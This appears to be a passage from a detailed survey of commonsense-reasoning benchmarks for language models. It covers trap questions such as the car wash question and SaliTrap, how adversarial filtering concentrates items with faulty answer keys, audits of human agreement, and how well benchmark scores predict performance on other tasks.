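The numbers are high, but the choice of cases weakens the conclusion. The experiment re-tested only cases where the model's original reply had pointed out the problem, so the model had already shown the knowledge. It left out replies that never mentioned the problem, where the model's knowledge is in question. The re-tested cases make up about 60% of GLM-5.1's failures, but only about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's and a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's.

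Wu and colleagues have better evidence from another experiment, which covered all 1,145 items. They told GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to check first whether the tools and conditions met the task's basic requirements, and to stop if they did not. GLM-5.1's score rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. The share of replies in which the model objected late or not at all fell from 27.1% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43.0% to 5.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The instruction contained no facts about funnels or compasses, so any correct explanation must have come from the models.

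Wu and colleagues report no results on feasible tasks. Every SaliTrap task includes something impossible, so a model that started objecting to every request would also improve. Li and colleagues found this problem with a similar prompt. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to imagine that the most important object or place in the question was unavailable. Its accuracy on trap questions hardly changed, but its rate of needless caution on the matching harmless questions rose by 31 points. A stricter version of the SaliTrap experiment would pair the open funnel with a bucket and require the model to object only to the funnel.

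Li and colleagues also tried stating the hidden condition, for example by adding that a couch is far too heavy to carry. As a control, they added an equally long remark about the couch's fabric cover. Compared with this control, stating the condition raised accuracy on trap questions by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B. The two models had originally missed 20% and 13% of these questions, so the added condition fixed most of their errors. The models can evidently use the condition when the question states it, but this result alone doesn't show that they already knew it, since stating it would also help a model that didn't.

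Researchers who want to know whether a model lacks a fact or just didn't use it have to ask the same model about the fact directly, and include false versions so that it can't succeed by always giving the same answer. None of these experiments does both for the replies in which models never mentioned the problem. The evidence that models had the knowledge is strong for the car wash question and for the SaliTrap items where they objected and then complied. They probably also had it for the rest of SaliTrap, but that is unproven.

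SaliTrap also has no human score. All 12 models failed the same 207 items, whereas only about 16 would be expected if their failures were independent. Those items may be unusually hard, or their official answers may be doubtful. The compass item, for example, describes a magnetic field of 15,000 gauss, and many adults may not know what that would do to a compass. People would also have to be tested under the same rules as the models, because a helpful person might well point out the problem and then do the calculation anyway.

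### Trick questions and questions that become famous

A common objection is that these are trick questions. Asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away implies that the distance matters and that both options would work, so a cooperative listener thinks about convenience. More than a quarter of Rapidata's 10,000 participants chose walking, which gives the objection some support. The objection is even stronger for SaliTrap, because hardly anyone plans to move sand in a funnel.

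The objection explains why people and models go wrong, but telling someone who wants a clean car to walk is still useless advice. It also can't explain why GLM-5.1 so often points out that a request is impossible and then plans it anyway. It is a better argument against using scores on trap questions to estimate how often a model gives bad everyday advice, because the questions were chosen to mislead.

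Thousands of people have discussed the car wash question online, so a model can learn the answer from its training text or find it in a web search. When Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose driving in a later Opper poll, its reply cited the published car wash test. A correct answer obtained this way is weak evidence that the model would handle a question nobody had written about.

Some models still get the question wrong even though it is now famous. In *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later Opper poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. In another Opper poll, which gave the distance as 50 yards, 31 of 48 models chose walking. When Opper changed the distance to 8,500 metres, 44 of 46 chose driving, so most models were still basing their answer on the distance. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, chose driving and gave the right reason in an Opper poll, but it was asked only once.

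New questions of the same kind are a better test than the famous one. In Li and colleagues' 500-prompt test, 14 models averaged 61.5% on questions where an object has to be at the destination, and between 82% and 93% on questions with other kinds of hidden condition. On CORE-100 in July 2026, only 47% of GPT-5.4's replies to questions of this kind were right. One of these questions asks whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, and the ten models tested correctly chose driving in an average of 46% of their replies.

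## Whether people agree on the answers to adversarial items

SaliTrap and BrainBench have no human scores, so nobody knows how often people would choose their official answers. This matters more in an adversarial benchmark than in an ordinary one. A model can fail an item by making a mistake or by giving a sensible answer that the answer key counts as wrong, and a builder who keeps the items that a model fails keeps both kinds of item.

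### How faulty items accumulate

In a hypothetical example, a benchmark builder starts with 1,000 items, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. The model answers 90% of the 950 correctly labeled items correctly and fails 95. On the faulty items, it mostly gives the answer a sensible person would give, so it is scored as wrong on 45 of the 50. If the builder keeps only the items the model failed, the new benchmark has 140 items, and 45 of them (32%) are faulty, up from 5% in the original collection.

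With f for the original share of faulty items, w for the share of those that the key marks wrong, and e for the model's error rate on sound items, the formula is

faulty share after selection = f·w / (f·w + (1 − f)·e)

A smaller e gives a larger result, so the problem gets worse as the adversary model improves:

| Error rate on sound items | Sound items kept | Faulty items kept | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
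| 30% | 285 | 45 | 14% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 2% | 19 | 45 | 70% |

A later model that always gave the sensible answer would score only about 30% on the benchmark in the last row, because 45 of the official answers are wrong.

Human checking helps, but it has to be accurate. If checkers catch 80% of the faulty items in the middle row and wrongly discard 5% of the sound ones, 9 faulty and about 90 sound items remain. The faulty share is then 9%, still nearly twice what it was before the selection.

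Researchers can also use the effect to clean a benchmark. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes an audit of 2,356 questions about videos of social situations from Social-IQ 2.0, a different dataset from Social IQA. The auditors ranked the questions by how many of several models answered them correctly, and read them in that order. They removed 192 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise broken, and eventually reached a run of 300 sound questions. If 1% of the questions at that point had been faulty, the chance of such a run would have been only about 5%. Checking the questions that several models get wrong is evidently a good way to find broken ones, which is a reason to worry about benchmarks made up of such questions.

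### Filtering the same items with 18 different models

WinoGrande's builders filtered it with AFLite, using a single adversary model, RoBERTa. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined how much the choice of adversary matters. They ran AFLite with 18 models in turn, including RoBERTa-large, and then tested all 18 on each filtered set. Two of their four datasets, SNLI and MNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another. The other two are Social IQA and Cosmos QA, which uses multiple-choice questions to test common sense about short personal stories. The researchers changed AFLite so that its classifiers trained only on training items and the evaluation items did not influence the filtering.

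Stronger adversaries made the remaining items harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. The effect was milder on the two commonsense datasets, where most models stayed far above chance. Phang and colleagues suggest that these datasets were harder to begin with, so AFLite's simple classifiers were less able to identify the easy items.

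The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Some of this is unavoidable, because when all the models score between 35% and 45%, a handful of items can move one of them several places. On Social IQA and Cosmos QA, the better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied. Models dropped most when they were tested on items filtered with themselves. Nearly all of them fell several places and none rose, though the weakest had no room to fall. RoBERTa's score on WinoGrande therefore probably understates how well it compares with other models.

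SNLI and MNLI include five people's individual labels for each validation item, so Phang and colleagues could check whether people had agreed. The items that AFLite removed in its first round had high agreement whichever model did the filtering. Among the items that survived, agreement fell as the adversary got stronger, as expected from the arithmetic above. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They also did not measure agreement on Social IQA or Cosmos QA, where filtering affected scores less and may also have affected agreement less.

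Items that people write against a model show a similar bias. ANLI is a set of sentence pairs written over three rounds to fool a model. RoBERTa-large, the adversary in the last two rounds, scored clearly below chance on them, while most other models scored near chance. In a later workshop abstract, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added a third method, in which a program alters existing items. They found the same instability in rankings and advised researchers to "tread carefully" with all three.

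### The case against adversarial test sets, and the defence

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting items on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark, though they accept that standard benchmarks had become too easy and contained artifacts. One of their objections is that this method rewards models for differing from the adversary, the model whose failures are collected, even if they are no better. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 items wrong, but only 20 of those items are the same. On a benchmark made of A's failures, A scores zero and B scores 80%, although they were equally accurate on the full set. A developer could seek this advantage deliberately by training a model without the text that the adversary was trained on.

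They also object that the selection removes whole skills from the test. If the adversary already answers questions about sizes and containers correctly, few of those questions stay in the test, and a later model could be bad at them and still score well.

Bowman and Dahl would rather repair conventional benchmarks, which draw test items from the same source as training items and include them whether or not a model fails them. This is expensive because detecting small improvements in accurate models takes many items. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a model's errors as one from 80% to 81%, but takes about a hundred times as many items to detect. They estimate that 500,000 simple items with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars.

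In the same month, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argued the opposite in *Dynabench*. Neither paper replies directly to the other, but Kiela and colleagues discuss many of the same objections. Dynabench is an online platform for writing items with a model in the loop, in repeated rounds against ever stronger models. Its builders started with worst cases because they consider them more important than average cases for systems that people rely on.

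They concede that the items may be unnatural and that they can't anticipate models that don't exist yet. They recommend using several models with different designs so that a dataset doesn't depend too heavily on one adversary. They also recommend testing new models on items from all earlier rounds and on good conventional test sets, so that progress on the latest weakness doesn't hide the return of an old one.

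Using several adversaries should make the test less unfair to any one model. But Phang and colleagues point out that this would not fix low agreement among people, which they found with every adversary. Having other people check the questions addresses low agreement more directly, although it can't stop writers from turning to questions that are hard for everyone. Kiela and colleagues themselves cite a reading-comprehension study in which human performance fell as the model in the loop got stronger.

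Dynabench's main measure is the number of model errors confirmed by people other than the writer, divided by the number of items written, including those the model got right. Counting the model's successes makes it better than a score on failures alone. The rate ranged from 33% to 44% on the platform's first four tasks, none of which was a commonsense test. Because the writers were trying to fool the model, even this rate is a poor guide to how often the model fails on ordinary questions.

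The two proposals are fairly close in practice. Bowman and Dahl would allow occasional adversarial contests alongside a conventional benchmark, and Kiela and colleagues want conventional test sets alongside the adversarial ones. Bowman and Dahl have the better argument about measuring how common a failure is, because that requires items chosen without regard to the model's answers. But their remedy also depends on reliable official answers, and audits of commonsense benchmarks have found many doubtful ones.

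### Plausibility ratings for Social IQA and CommonsenseQA

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) took 125 validation items from each of these two benchmarks. They showed people one answer option at a time and asked how plausible it was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each option, giving 5,000 ratings in total, and nobody rated more than one option for the same question. Separately, five to ten people saw each complete item and chose the best answer.

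In 22.4% of the items from each benchmark, the option with the highest average rating was not the official answer. In one Social IQA item, Ash retakes a failed test and redeems themselves, and the question is how Ash will feel. People gave "proud" an average rating of 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6. All three are reasonable, but "proud" is not the official answer. Social IQA may be especially prone to such mismatches because Sap and colleagues took distractors from another question about the same scene, and some of these may fit both questions.

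The researchers then read all the items with a mismatch and an equal number without one. Most of the mismatched items were ambiguous or had options that did not fit the question, while most of the others had no obvious problem. Their next test compared people and nine language models on the two groups:

| | Social IQA, no mismatch | Social IQA, mismatch | CommonsenseQA, no mismatch | CommonsenseQA, mismatch |
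|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 94.4% | 71.2% | 92.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 89.9% | 53.8% | 92.0% | 59.3% |
| Yi, 34B | 94.4% | 61.5% | 90.9% | 70.4% |
| LLaMA 2, 70B | 87.6% | 57.7% | 85.2% | 66.7% |
| Average of nine models | 84.1% | 53.8% | 82.8% | 63.4% |

These percentages imply that GPT-4 failed 39 of the test's 230 items, and that 23 of those 39 had a mismatch. Keeping only the items GPT-4 failed would therefore have raised the share of doubtful items from 23% to 59%. This is the selection effect in real data, although 39 failures is a small sample.

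A mismatch doesn't prove that the official answer is wrong, partly because an average of five ratings is imprecise. When people saw all the options together, their majority vote agreed with the official answer on about 71% of the mismatched items and over 87% of all items. On these benchmarks, most people probably reject the official answer on closer to one in eight items than one in four.

Other audits also find many doubtful items, but they count different things. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to flag items with unclear questions or options as candidates for human review. It flagged 18.4% of CommonsenseQA and 2.8% of MMLU, a collection of exam questions on academic subjects. In another part of the audit, reviewers kept only 9 of 30 suspicious items as possible faults in the benchmarks. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*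 (2025) reports that people who relabelled several common AI benchmarks often disagreed with the official answers.

Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, went further and filtered Social IQA, keeping about 1,300 of roughly 2,000 validation items, according to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. A strict filter discards unclear items as well as those with wrong answers, so removing about a third of the items doesn't mean that a third of the official answers are wrong. But a model that misses 10% of the original items could be making most of its errors on the removed ones.

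### Disagreement over single sentences

*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people's labels vary. The larger of its two experiments used 2,000 sentences from ComVE, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple". Crowd workers (244 in total) saw the sentences one at a time and judged each as plausible or implausible, and every sentence got five labels. All five workers agreed on 1,249 sentences (62%), one dissented on 497 (25%), and they split three to two on 254 (13%).

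Some of these splits must come from random mistakes. About 10% of all labels disagreed with the majority. If every worker had randomly mislabeled 10% of the sentences, and all the sentences had been equally clear, workers would still have split three to two on about 162 of them. The actual number is 254, so some sentences cause more disagreement than others, but a three-to-two split is only weak evidence that a particular sentence is unclear.

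The format probably added to the disagreement. The ComVE task is normally to choose which sentence of a pair makes more sense, but the workers saw only one sentence at a time, so they each had to decide for themselves how odd a sentence must be to count as implausible. DeBERTa-large had similar difficulty judging COM2SENSE statements separately.

Kejriwal and colleagues then gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from each group. It matched ComVE's official answers on 95% of the unanimous sentences, 86% of those with one dissenter and 76% of those split three to two. Weighting these results by the size of each group gives an overall accuracy of about 90%. About a third of the errors would then fall on the three-to-two sentences, which make up only an eighth of the collection.

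The smaller experiment used TG-CSR, a set of questions about a holiday abroad, a camping trip, bad weather and a visit to the dentist. Six people from the researchers' institutions answered 2,379 items, some as multiple-choice questions and some as true-or-false statements. Each person's accuracy, measured against the most common answer of the other five, was typically above 85%.

To find out where the disagreement came from, the researchers coded every label as 0 or 1 and divided the unwanted variation into three parts:

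SN² = LN² + PN² + R

Level noise (LN) is the standard deviation of people's average labels, and it is high if some people say "true" more readily than others. Pattern noise (PN) measures how unevenly disagreement is spread over the items, and R is what remains. For the true-or-false camping questions, LN is 0.0004, PN is 0.049 and R is 0.061, so people hardly differed in how readily they said "true" overall.

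Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that pattern noise (PN) dominates, but they compare unsquared PN with R, which is already in squared units. In the same units, R is larger. PN is also an odd measure of disagreement, since it would be zero if people split evenly on every item. The counts of how many workers agreed are more informative.

### How far people share common sense

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) question whether commonsense items can have correct answers. They used ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people in the United States. According to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, these ratings came from an earlier study by Whiting and Watts. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. On average, 23 people rated each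 statement.

The researchers score each statement on two things. Consensus is c = 2 × |d − 0.5|, where d is the share of people who agree with it, so c is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Awareness, a, is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view. The statement's "commonsensicality" combines them:

m = √(c × a)

For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 86% of people agreed and 95% expected others to agree, so c is 0.73, a is 0.95 and m is 0.83. Only 12 of 21 people agreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up".

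The researchers repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and scored every statement in each half to see how stable these scores were. The two sets of scores correlated at r = 0.60, which the researchers call moderate and take as evidence that people's common sense varies a great deal. Part of the variation comes from the small number of raters, since each half had only about a dozen people per statement. A standard correction, 2r / (1 + r), puts the reliability of the full sample at 0.75.

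They also gave each person and each of 35 language models a score for how often they agreed with the majority and how often they predicted its view. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, did better than 64.5% of people, and Claude 3 Opus did better than about a third. This method needs no official answers, but it uses the majority's view in their place. The nine people who disagreed about showing up lost a point for consensus, although it is hard to see how their answer showed a lack of common sense.

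Nguyen and colleagues make a good case against using a single human score, because people differ in how well they do. Their broader claim, that commonsense questions rarely have a correct answer, holds better for some kinds of statement than for others. Nearly two-thirds of their statements were opinions, and the collection included 709 aphorisms and 668 statements from political campaign emails. Factual statements scored about nine points higher than opinions. Questions about whether a trophy fits in a suitcase are another kind, and on COM2SENSE, people's majority vote matched the official answer 96.5% of the time. There is therefore much more reason to doubt the official answers for Social IQA than for Winograd schemas.

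### What a human score has to show

*Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of benchmarks, lists several ways of measuring human performance, including the average score of individual judges, a majority vote and the score of experts. A benchmark should report both individual and majority scores, because the difference between them helps to separate slips from faulty items. If five people each answer correctly with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that most of them are right is

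P(majority right) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

On SWAG, a single worker scored 82.8%. From that, the formula predicts that a majority vote of five workers would score at least 96%, but it scored 88%. Voting corrected far fewer errors than it would have if the errors had been random, so on some items people must have tended to choose the same answer over the official one. The official answers to those items, or the questions themselves, should be rechecked.

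The people also have to answer the same items as the model, because a human score on the original collection doesn't show how well people do on the items that survive a filter. On HellaSwag's video captions, people scored only 60% immediately after filtering. The score also shouldn't come from the people who selected the items, since each item was kept only if they agreed on it.

Small groups of checkers let many doubtful items through. Suppose that 70% of people would choose an item's official answer. If at least four of five checkers must agree with that answer, the item has a 53% chance of passing. If 18 of 20 must agree, the chance falls to about 4%, while an item on which 95% of people agree still passes 92% of the time. Twenty checkers cost four times as much as five, but they are more affordable for an adversarial benchmark of a few hundred items than for a conventional one with tens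 of thousands.

The format should also match, because people who see one option at a time, as in Palta and colleagues' ratings, may prefer a different answer from people who see all the options together.

Items that fail these checks can still be useful if they are scored differently. Bowman and Dahl suggest either discarding them or asking models to predict how people's answers divide. If people split 60 to 40 between "proud" and "relieved", a model that gives the two similar probabilities has understood the situation better than one that is certain of either. Scoring this way requires many more human answers per item, and it doesn't suit items where people disagree only because the wording is bad.

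A model's failure on an item is good evidence of a gap in common sense when nearly everyone who answers the same item in the same form chooses the official answer. GPT-4 failed 39 items in the sample from Palta and colleagues. On 23 of these, people rated a different answer higher than the official one, so at most 16 of the failures come close to meeting that standard. Those 16 are among 177 items, and the majority vote of the human participants differed from the official answer on about 12 of the same 177. Individuals usually do worse than a majority, so GPT-4 may have done as well on these items as a typical person.

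## Whether a benchmark score predicts performance elsewhere

Even if a benchmark's official answers are correct, its scores may not measure common sense, because a model may learn to pick those answers by a method that works nowhere else. Researchers therefore also test models outside the benchmark. A person who knows that large things don't fit into small ones can use that fact to pack a car, follow a story or resolve a pronoun. If a model's high score comes from knowledge of this kind, the model should also do well on other tests of common sense, whereas a clue peculiar to one dataset's wording should help little on another. Shen and Kejriwal (2023) apply this expectation to fine-tuned models in *An experimental study measuring the generalization of fine‐tuned language representation models*. They expect that a model trained on any one benchmark should not do too much worse on the others.

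### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

Zellers and colleagues found that BERT-large scored 34.6% on HellaSwag after training on SWAG, 12 points lower than after training on HellaSwag itself. On the WikiHow items, which have no counterpart in SWAG, it scored only 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Training on HellaSwag and testing on SWAG lowered the score by 15 points, but the model still scored 69% on SWAG's film captions, a kind of text that HellaSwag lacks. The two benchmarks share a format, so an unfamiliar task can't explain the 28%. However, some of the loss on HellaSwag resulted from how it was made, because Zellers and colleagues had removed distractors that BERT found easy.

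Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, ran a wider version of this experiment. They trained a separate copy of a publicly available RoBERTa system on each of five benchmarks and tested every copy on all five. One of the benchmarks, CycIC, consists of five-option questions about time, places and everyday objects.

| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQA | CycIC |
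|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 81.9% | 61.1% | 70.2% | 53.1% | 44.2% |
| HellaSwag | 68.1% | 83.5% | 69.9% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
| PIQA | 68.0% | 56.4% | 75.6% | 51.0% | 37.1% |
| Social IQA | 68.8% | 60.4% | 68.7% | 76.9% | 50.8% |
| CycIC | 62.8% | 49.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 81.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 33.3% | 20% |

Every copy did best on the benchmark it had trained on. Kejriwal and Shen express the drop as a share of that best score:

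performance loss = (score after training on the same benchmark − score after training on another) / score after training on the same benchmark

The performance losses range from 7% (trained on aNLI, tested on PIQA) to 57% (trained on HellaSwag, tested on CycIC). Kejriwal and Shen did not alter any questions, and they argue that researchers can show that such models generalise poorly without an elaborate attack.

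Their measure understates some losses because it does not account for guessing. A model that only guessed on PIQA would still score 50%, a loss of just 34%, while on CycIC it would lose 75%. Subtracting chance from both scores before taking their ratio, as with the partial-input tests, gives the share of the model's margin over guessing that remains after training on a different benchmark. This share is 0.79 for the smallest loss, 0.25 for the largest, and 0.51 on average over the 20 combinations.

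Even that half may not all be transfer. The study gives no scores for RoBERTa before fine-tuning, and Zhou and colleagues had measured 50.0% for RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning on HellaSwag's video captions. The copy trained on CycIC scored about the same, though the video captions are an easier part of the benchmark. Some of the lost half may never have been common sense. A copy trained on Social IQA can learn which of several reasonable answers the benchmark's crowd workers tended to prefer, and that knowledge is useless elsewhere.

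Some individual errors are harder to excuse. One CycIC question asks which of an oven, a cargo aircraft, a bicycle, a desk and a bookcase is usually the biggest. The copy trained on CycIC got it right, and the other four all gave the same wrong answer. A PIQA item divided the copies in the same way, but it is weaker evidence because its two options differ only in whether the filling goes "onto" or "into" a taco shell.

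On aNLI and PIQA, Kejriwal and Shen also noticed that whenever the other four copies were all wrong, they gave the same wrong answer. This was inevitable because each item in these benchmarks has only two options, but Kejriwal and Shen suspected a bias towards certain options. Shen adds in *The Generalization and Robustness of Transformer-Based Language Models on Commonsense Reasoning* that the two researchers had not checked whether the general result holds for GPT-type models.

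### When training on one benchmark improves another

Other experiments found gains. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande, and it then scored 90.1% on the original Winograd sentences without further training. A copy trained on DPR, an older collection of 1,886 similar questions by students, scored 83.1%. The result on COPA, which asks about causes and effects, was more surprising:

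| RoBERTa trained on | COPA |
|---|---|
| WinoGrande only | 84.4% |
| COPA only | 86.4% |
| WinoGrande, then COPA | 90.6% |
| *People* | *99.0%* |

Sakaguchi and colleagues think the gain on COPA suggests that WinoGrande teaches something of general use, because the two tasks are very different. But they advise taking these results with "a grain of salt", because the datasets may share artifacts, and a model that learns to exploit those artifacts in one dataset would then do better on all of them.

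The second reading depends on which artifacts the datasets could share. The word "a" in COPA's options is probably not one of them, because a WinoGrande item offers two nouns from the same sentence. Associations such as the one between "trembled" and "nervous" could easily help on both datasets. The 4.2-point gain is also somewhat uncertain, because it is only about two standard errors on COPA's 500 test items, and Sakaguchi and colleagues could not reproduce the published score for training on COPA alone.

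Later work found a third explanation, that the first round of training mainly gives the model practice. Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on one of 11 tasks and then on one of 10 others. They concluded that tasks requiring complex inference tend to be the most helpful first step. Training first on CommonsenseQA raised COPA scores by 8.7 points, and training first on HellaSwag raised them by 6.7. But training first on Social IQA lowered COPA scores by 3.7 points, and lowered scores on the ten target tasks by 7.9 points on average. For a true-or-false version of the Winograd questions, the most helpful first task was a set of questions about the roles that words play around a verb, which is not a commonsense benchmark. The COPA and Winograd validation sets have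 only 100 and 104 items, so a difference of four points is about four items.

In *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, Chang and Lu (2021) tested whether training on HellaSwag before fine-tuning on another task helps because models learn common sense from it. They replaced HellaSwag with two substitutes. One was HellaSwag's endings without the contexts. For the other, they cut Wikipedia sentences in half, had GPT-2 write three false endings for each, and trained RoBERTa-large to pick the real one. Over 36 training runs for each combination of tasks, both substitutes helped about as much as HellaSwag, including on Social IQA and WinoGrande. As few as 2,000 examples of the endings alone produced a noticeable gain.

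Much of the benefit came from fewer training runs failing outright. Chang and Lu suspect that the first task teaches RoBERTa to gather the meaning of a whole text in one place, where the new scoring layer can use it. But training first on grammaticality judgements, or on HellaSwag with the words of the false endings shuffled, lowered the best score on a medium-sized version of WinoGrande by 3.8 and 3.5 points respectively. The endings without contexts still involve some common sense, because many of the false ones are nonsense in any context. The Wikipedia substitute is therefore the stronger evidence that a gain on a commonsense benchmark can come from training that teaches little common sense.

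The best counter-evidence comes from Lourie and colleagues. They compared commonsense benchmarks with GLUE, a general collection of language tasks, as preparation for T5-large. Training first on five commonsense benchmarks raised the score on the sixth every time, by between 0.2 and 2.0 points. Training first on GLUE raised four of the six scores by less than a point and lowered the other two. When T5 trained on the commonsense benchmarks and CommonsenseQA at the same time, it needed about 5,000 CommonsenseQA items to match the performance it otherwise reached with 10,000.

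This shows that the commonsense benchmarks share something that GLUE lacks, but it may be their format, since all six are multiple-choice tests. T5 had also seen GLUE in pretraining, so GLUE had less to add. In another experiment, Lourie and colleagues trained T5 on everyday facts from ConceptNet and a similar database, ATOMIC. They found a clear benefit only on Social IQA, whose questions were based on ATOMIC, although the training should have helped more widely if missing knowledge had been the obstacle. They point out that the facts were not in question form and that T5 had to write them instead of choosing between options, so the experiment does not rule out a transfer of knowledge.

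### Comparing how benchmarks rank many models

Most people now use language models without fine-tuning them on a benchmark. For such models, researchers can ask whether those that score high on one test also score high on another. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores and compares only their order. If no two models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

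Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they have no overall relationship. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another task, the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

A high correlation between two commonsense benchmarks does not show that either one measures common sense specifically. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives a parallel example: if scores on one mathematics test follow scores on geography trivia as closely as they follow another mathematics test, neither mathematics test measures anything specifically mathematical. Language models come close to this situation, because a large, well-trained model tends to do better at nearly everything.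 *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten common benchmarks.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.95 between WinoGrande and HellaSwag. Its statistical model needed an extra link between these two tests even with a strong general factor included, so they seem to share something besides general ability. That could be common sense or the way the tests are built. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined 56 benchmarks with 53 models and found that reasoning tests and knowledge tests correlated about as strongly with each other as among themselves. In one analysis, a shared answer format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly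 as a shared subject did.

### Predicting eight other tasks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), by Ine Gevers and Walter Daelemans of the University of Antwerp, is the most direct test of criterion validity for commonsense benchmarks. They tested 23 open models from six families (Pythia, OPT, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral), with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered four benchmarks (WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and PIQA) and a revised version of each. The revisions were the paraphrased WinoWhat, the filtered GoldenSwag, a filtered Social IQA and a paraphrased PIQA. Three controls covered grammar, mathematics and logic, and graduate-level science.

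They then compared these scores with performance on eight other tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge. They removed ambiguous or unnatural items from several of the tasks to make the official answers clear, which left some tasks very small. The last column of the table shows predictions for model families that the prediction program had not seen. Macro-F1 gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model gains little by always giving the most common one.

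| Task | What a model must work out | Items | Did commonsense scores predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What someone with a mistaken belief will think | about 192 | Yes, on both measures |
| TRIP | Which course of physical events is possible | about 100 | Yes, on both measures |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | about 201 | Weakly, on both measures |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating it | about 121 | On macro-F1 only |
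| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is a request | about 64 | On macro-F1 only |
| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 | On accuracy, the only measure used |
| SARC7 | Sarcasm | about 100 | No |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No |

Except for WinoWhat, the repaired benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals did, and none was a reliably better predictor than its original. The clearest difference was that WinoWhat predicted the ranking on False Beliefs worse than WinoGrande did, with a correlation of 0.351 compared with 0.883. One possible reason is that WinoWhat's scoring gives more weight to a model's general preference for one noun over the other.

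The rankings were of little use for choosing a model. On average, a model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on another task by about six places, compared with the 7.7 expected if the two rankings of 23 models were unrelated. Only about one of a benchmark's top three models was also in the top three on a typical task. On Implicature, models with better commonsense scores tended to have lower macro-F1.

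Strong correlations were mostly confined to False Beliefs and TRIP. To test whether general ability could explain them, Gevers and Daelemans computed partial correlations, which remove the part of each ranking predictable from a model's size, family and control scores and compare what is left. None of these partial correlations remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many pairs.

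The analysis has little statistical power because it covers only 23 models and adjusts for six families, size and the controls. Even without the correction, a partial correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant. Some of the estimates were still large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP. The analysis therefore leaves open whether commonsense scores predict anything beyond what general ability predicts.

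### Predicting a family that was left out

Gevers and Daelemans also used a test that asks a more practical question: do commonsense scores help to predict how a new kind of model will do? Models in one family share much of their training, so predicting one from its siblings would be too easy. The researchers therefore left out one whole family at a time. With Gemma left out, for example, a program learned from the other 20 models how task scores depend on size and control scores, and then predicted the scores of the three Gemma models. It did this again with the commonsense scores added. After all six families had taken their turn, the researchers measured the accuracy of the predictions with

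R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A perfect prediction gives 1, and predicting the average score for every model gives 0. A negative value means the predictions were less accurate than using the average.

| Task (accuracy) | Size and controls only | With commonsense scores |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| TRIP | 0.04 | 0.45 |

These are the best results among the versions with original scores, revised scores or both. The first column is calculated from the reported improvements. Commonsense scores clearly improved the predictions, including for families not used to fit the program. But the gain on False Beliefs looks large partly because the controls predicted worse than no information at all. Graduate-level science and college mathematics are probably too hard for most models of this size, so scores on them may be mostly noise and a poor measure of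 general ability. Broader and easier controls might have predicted much of what the commonsense scores did.

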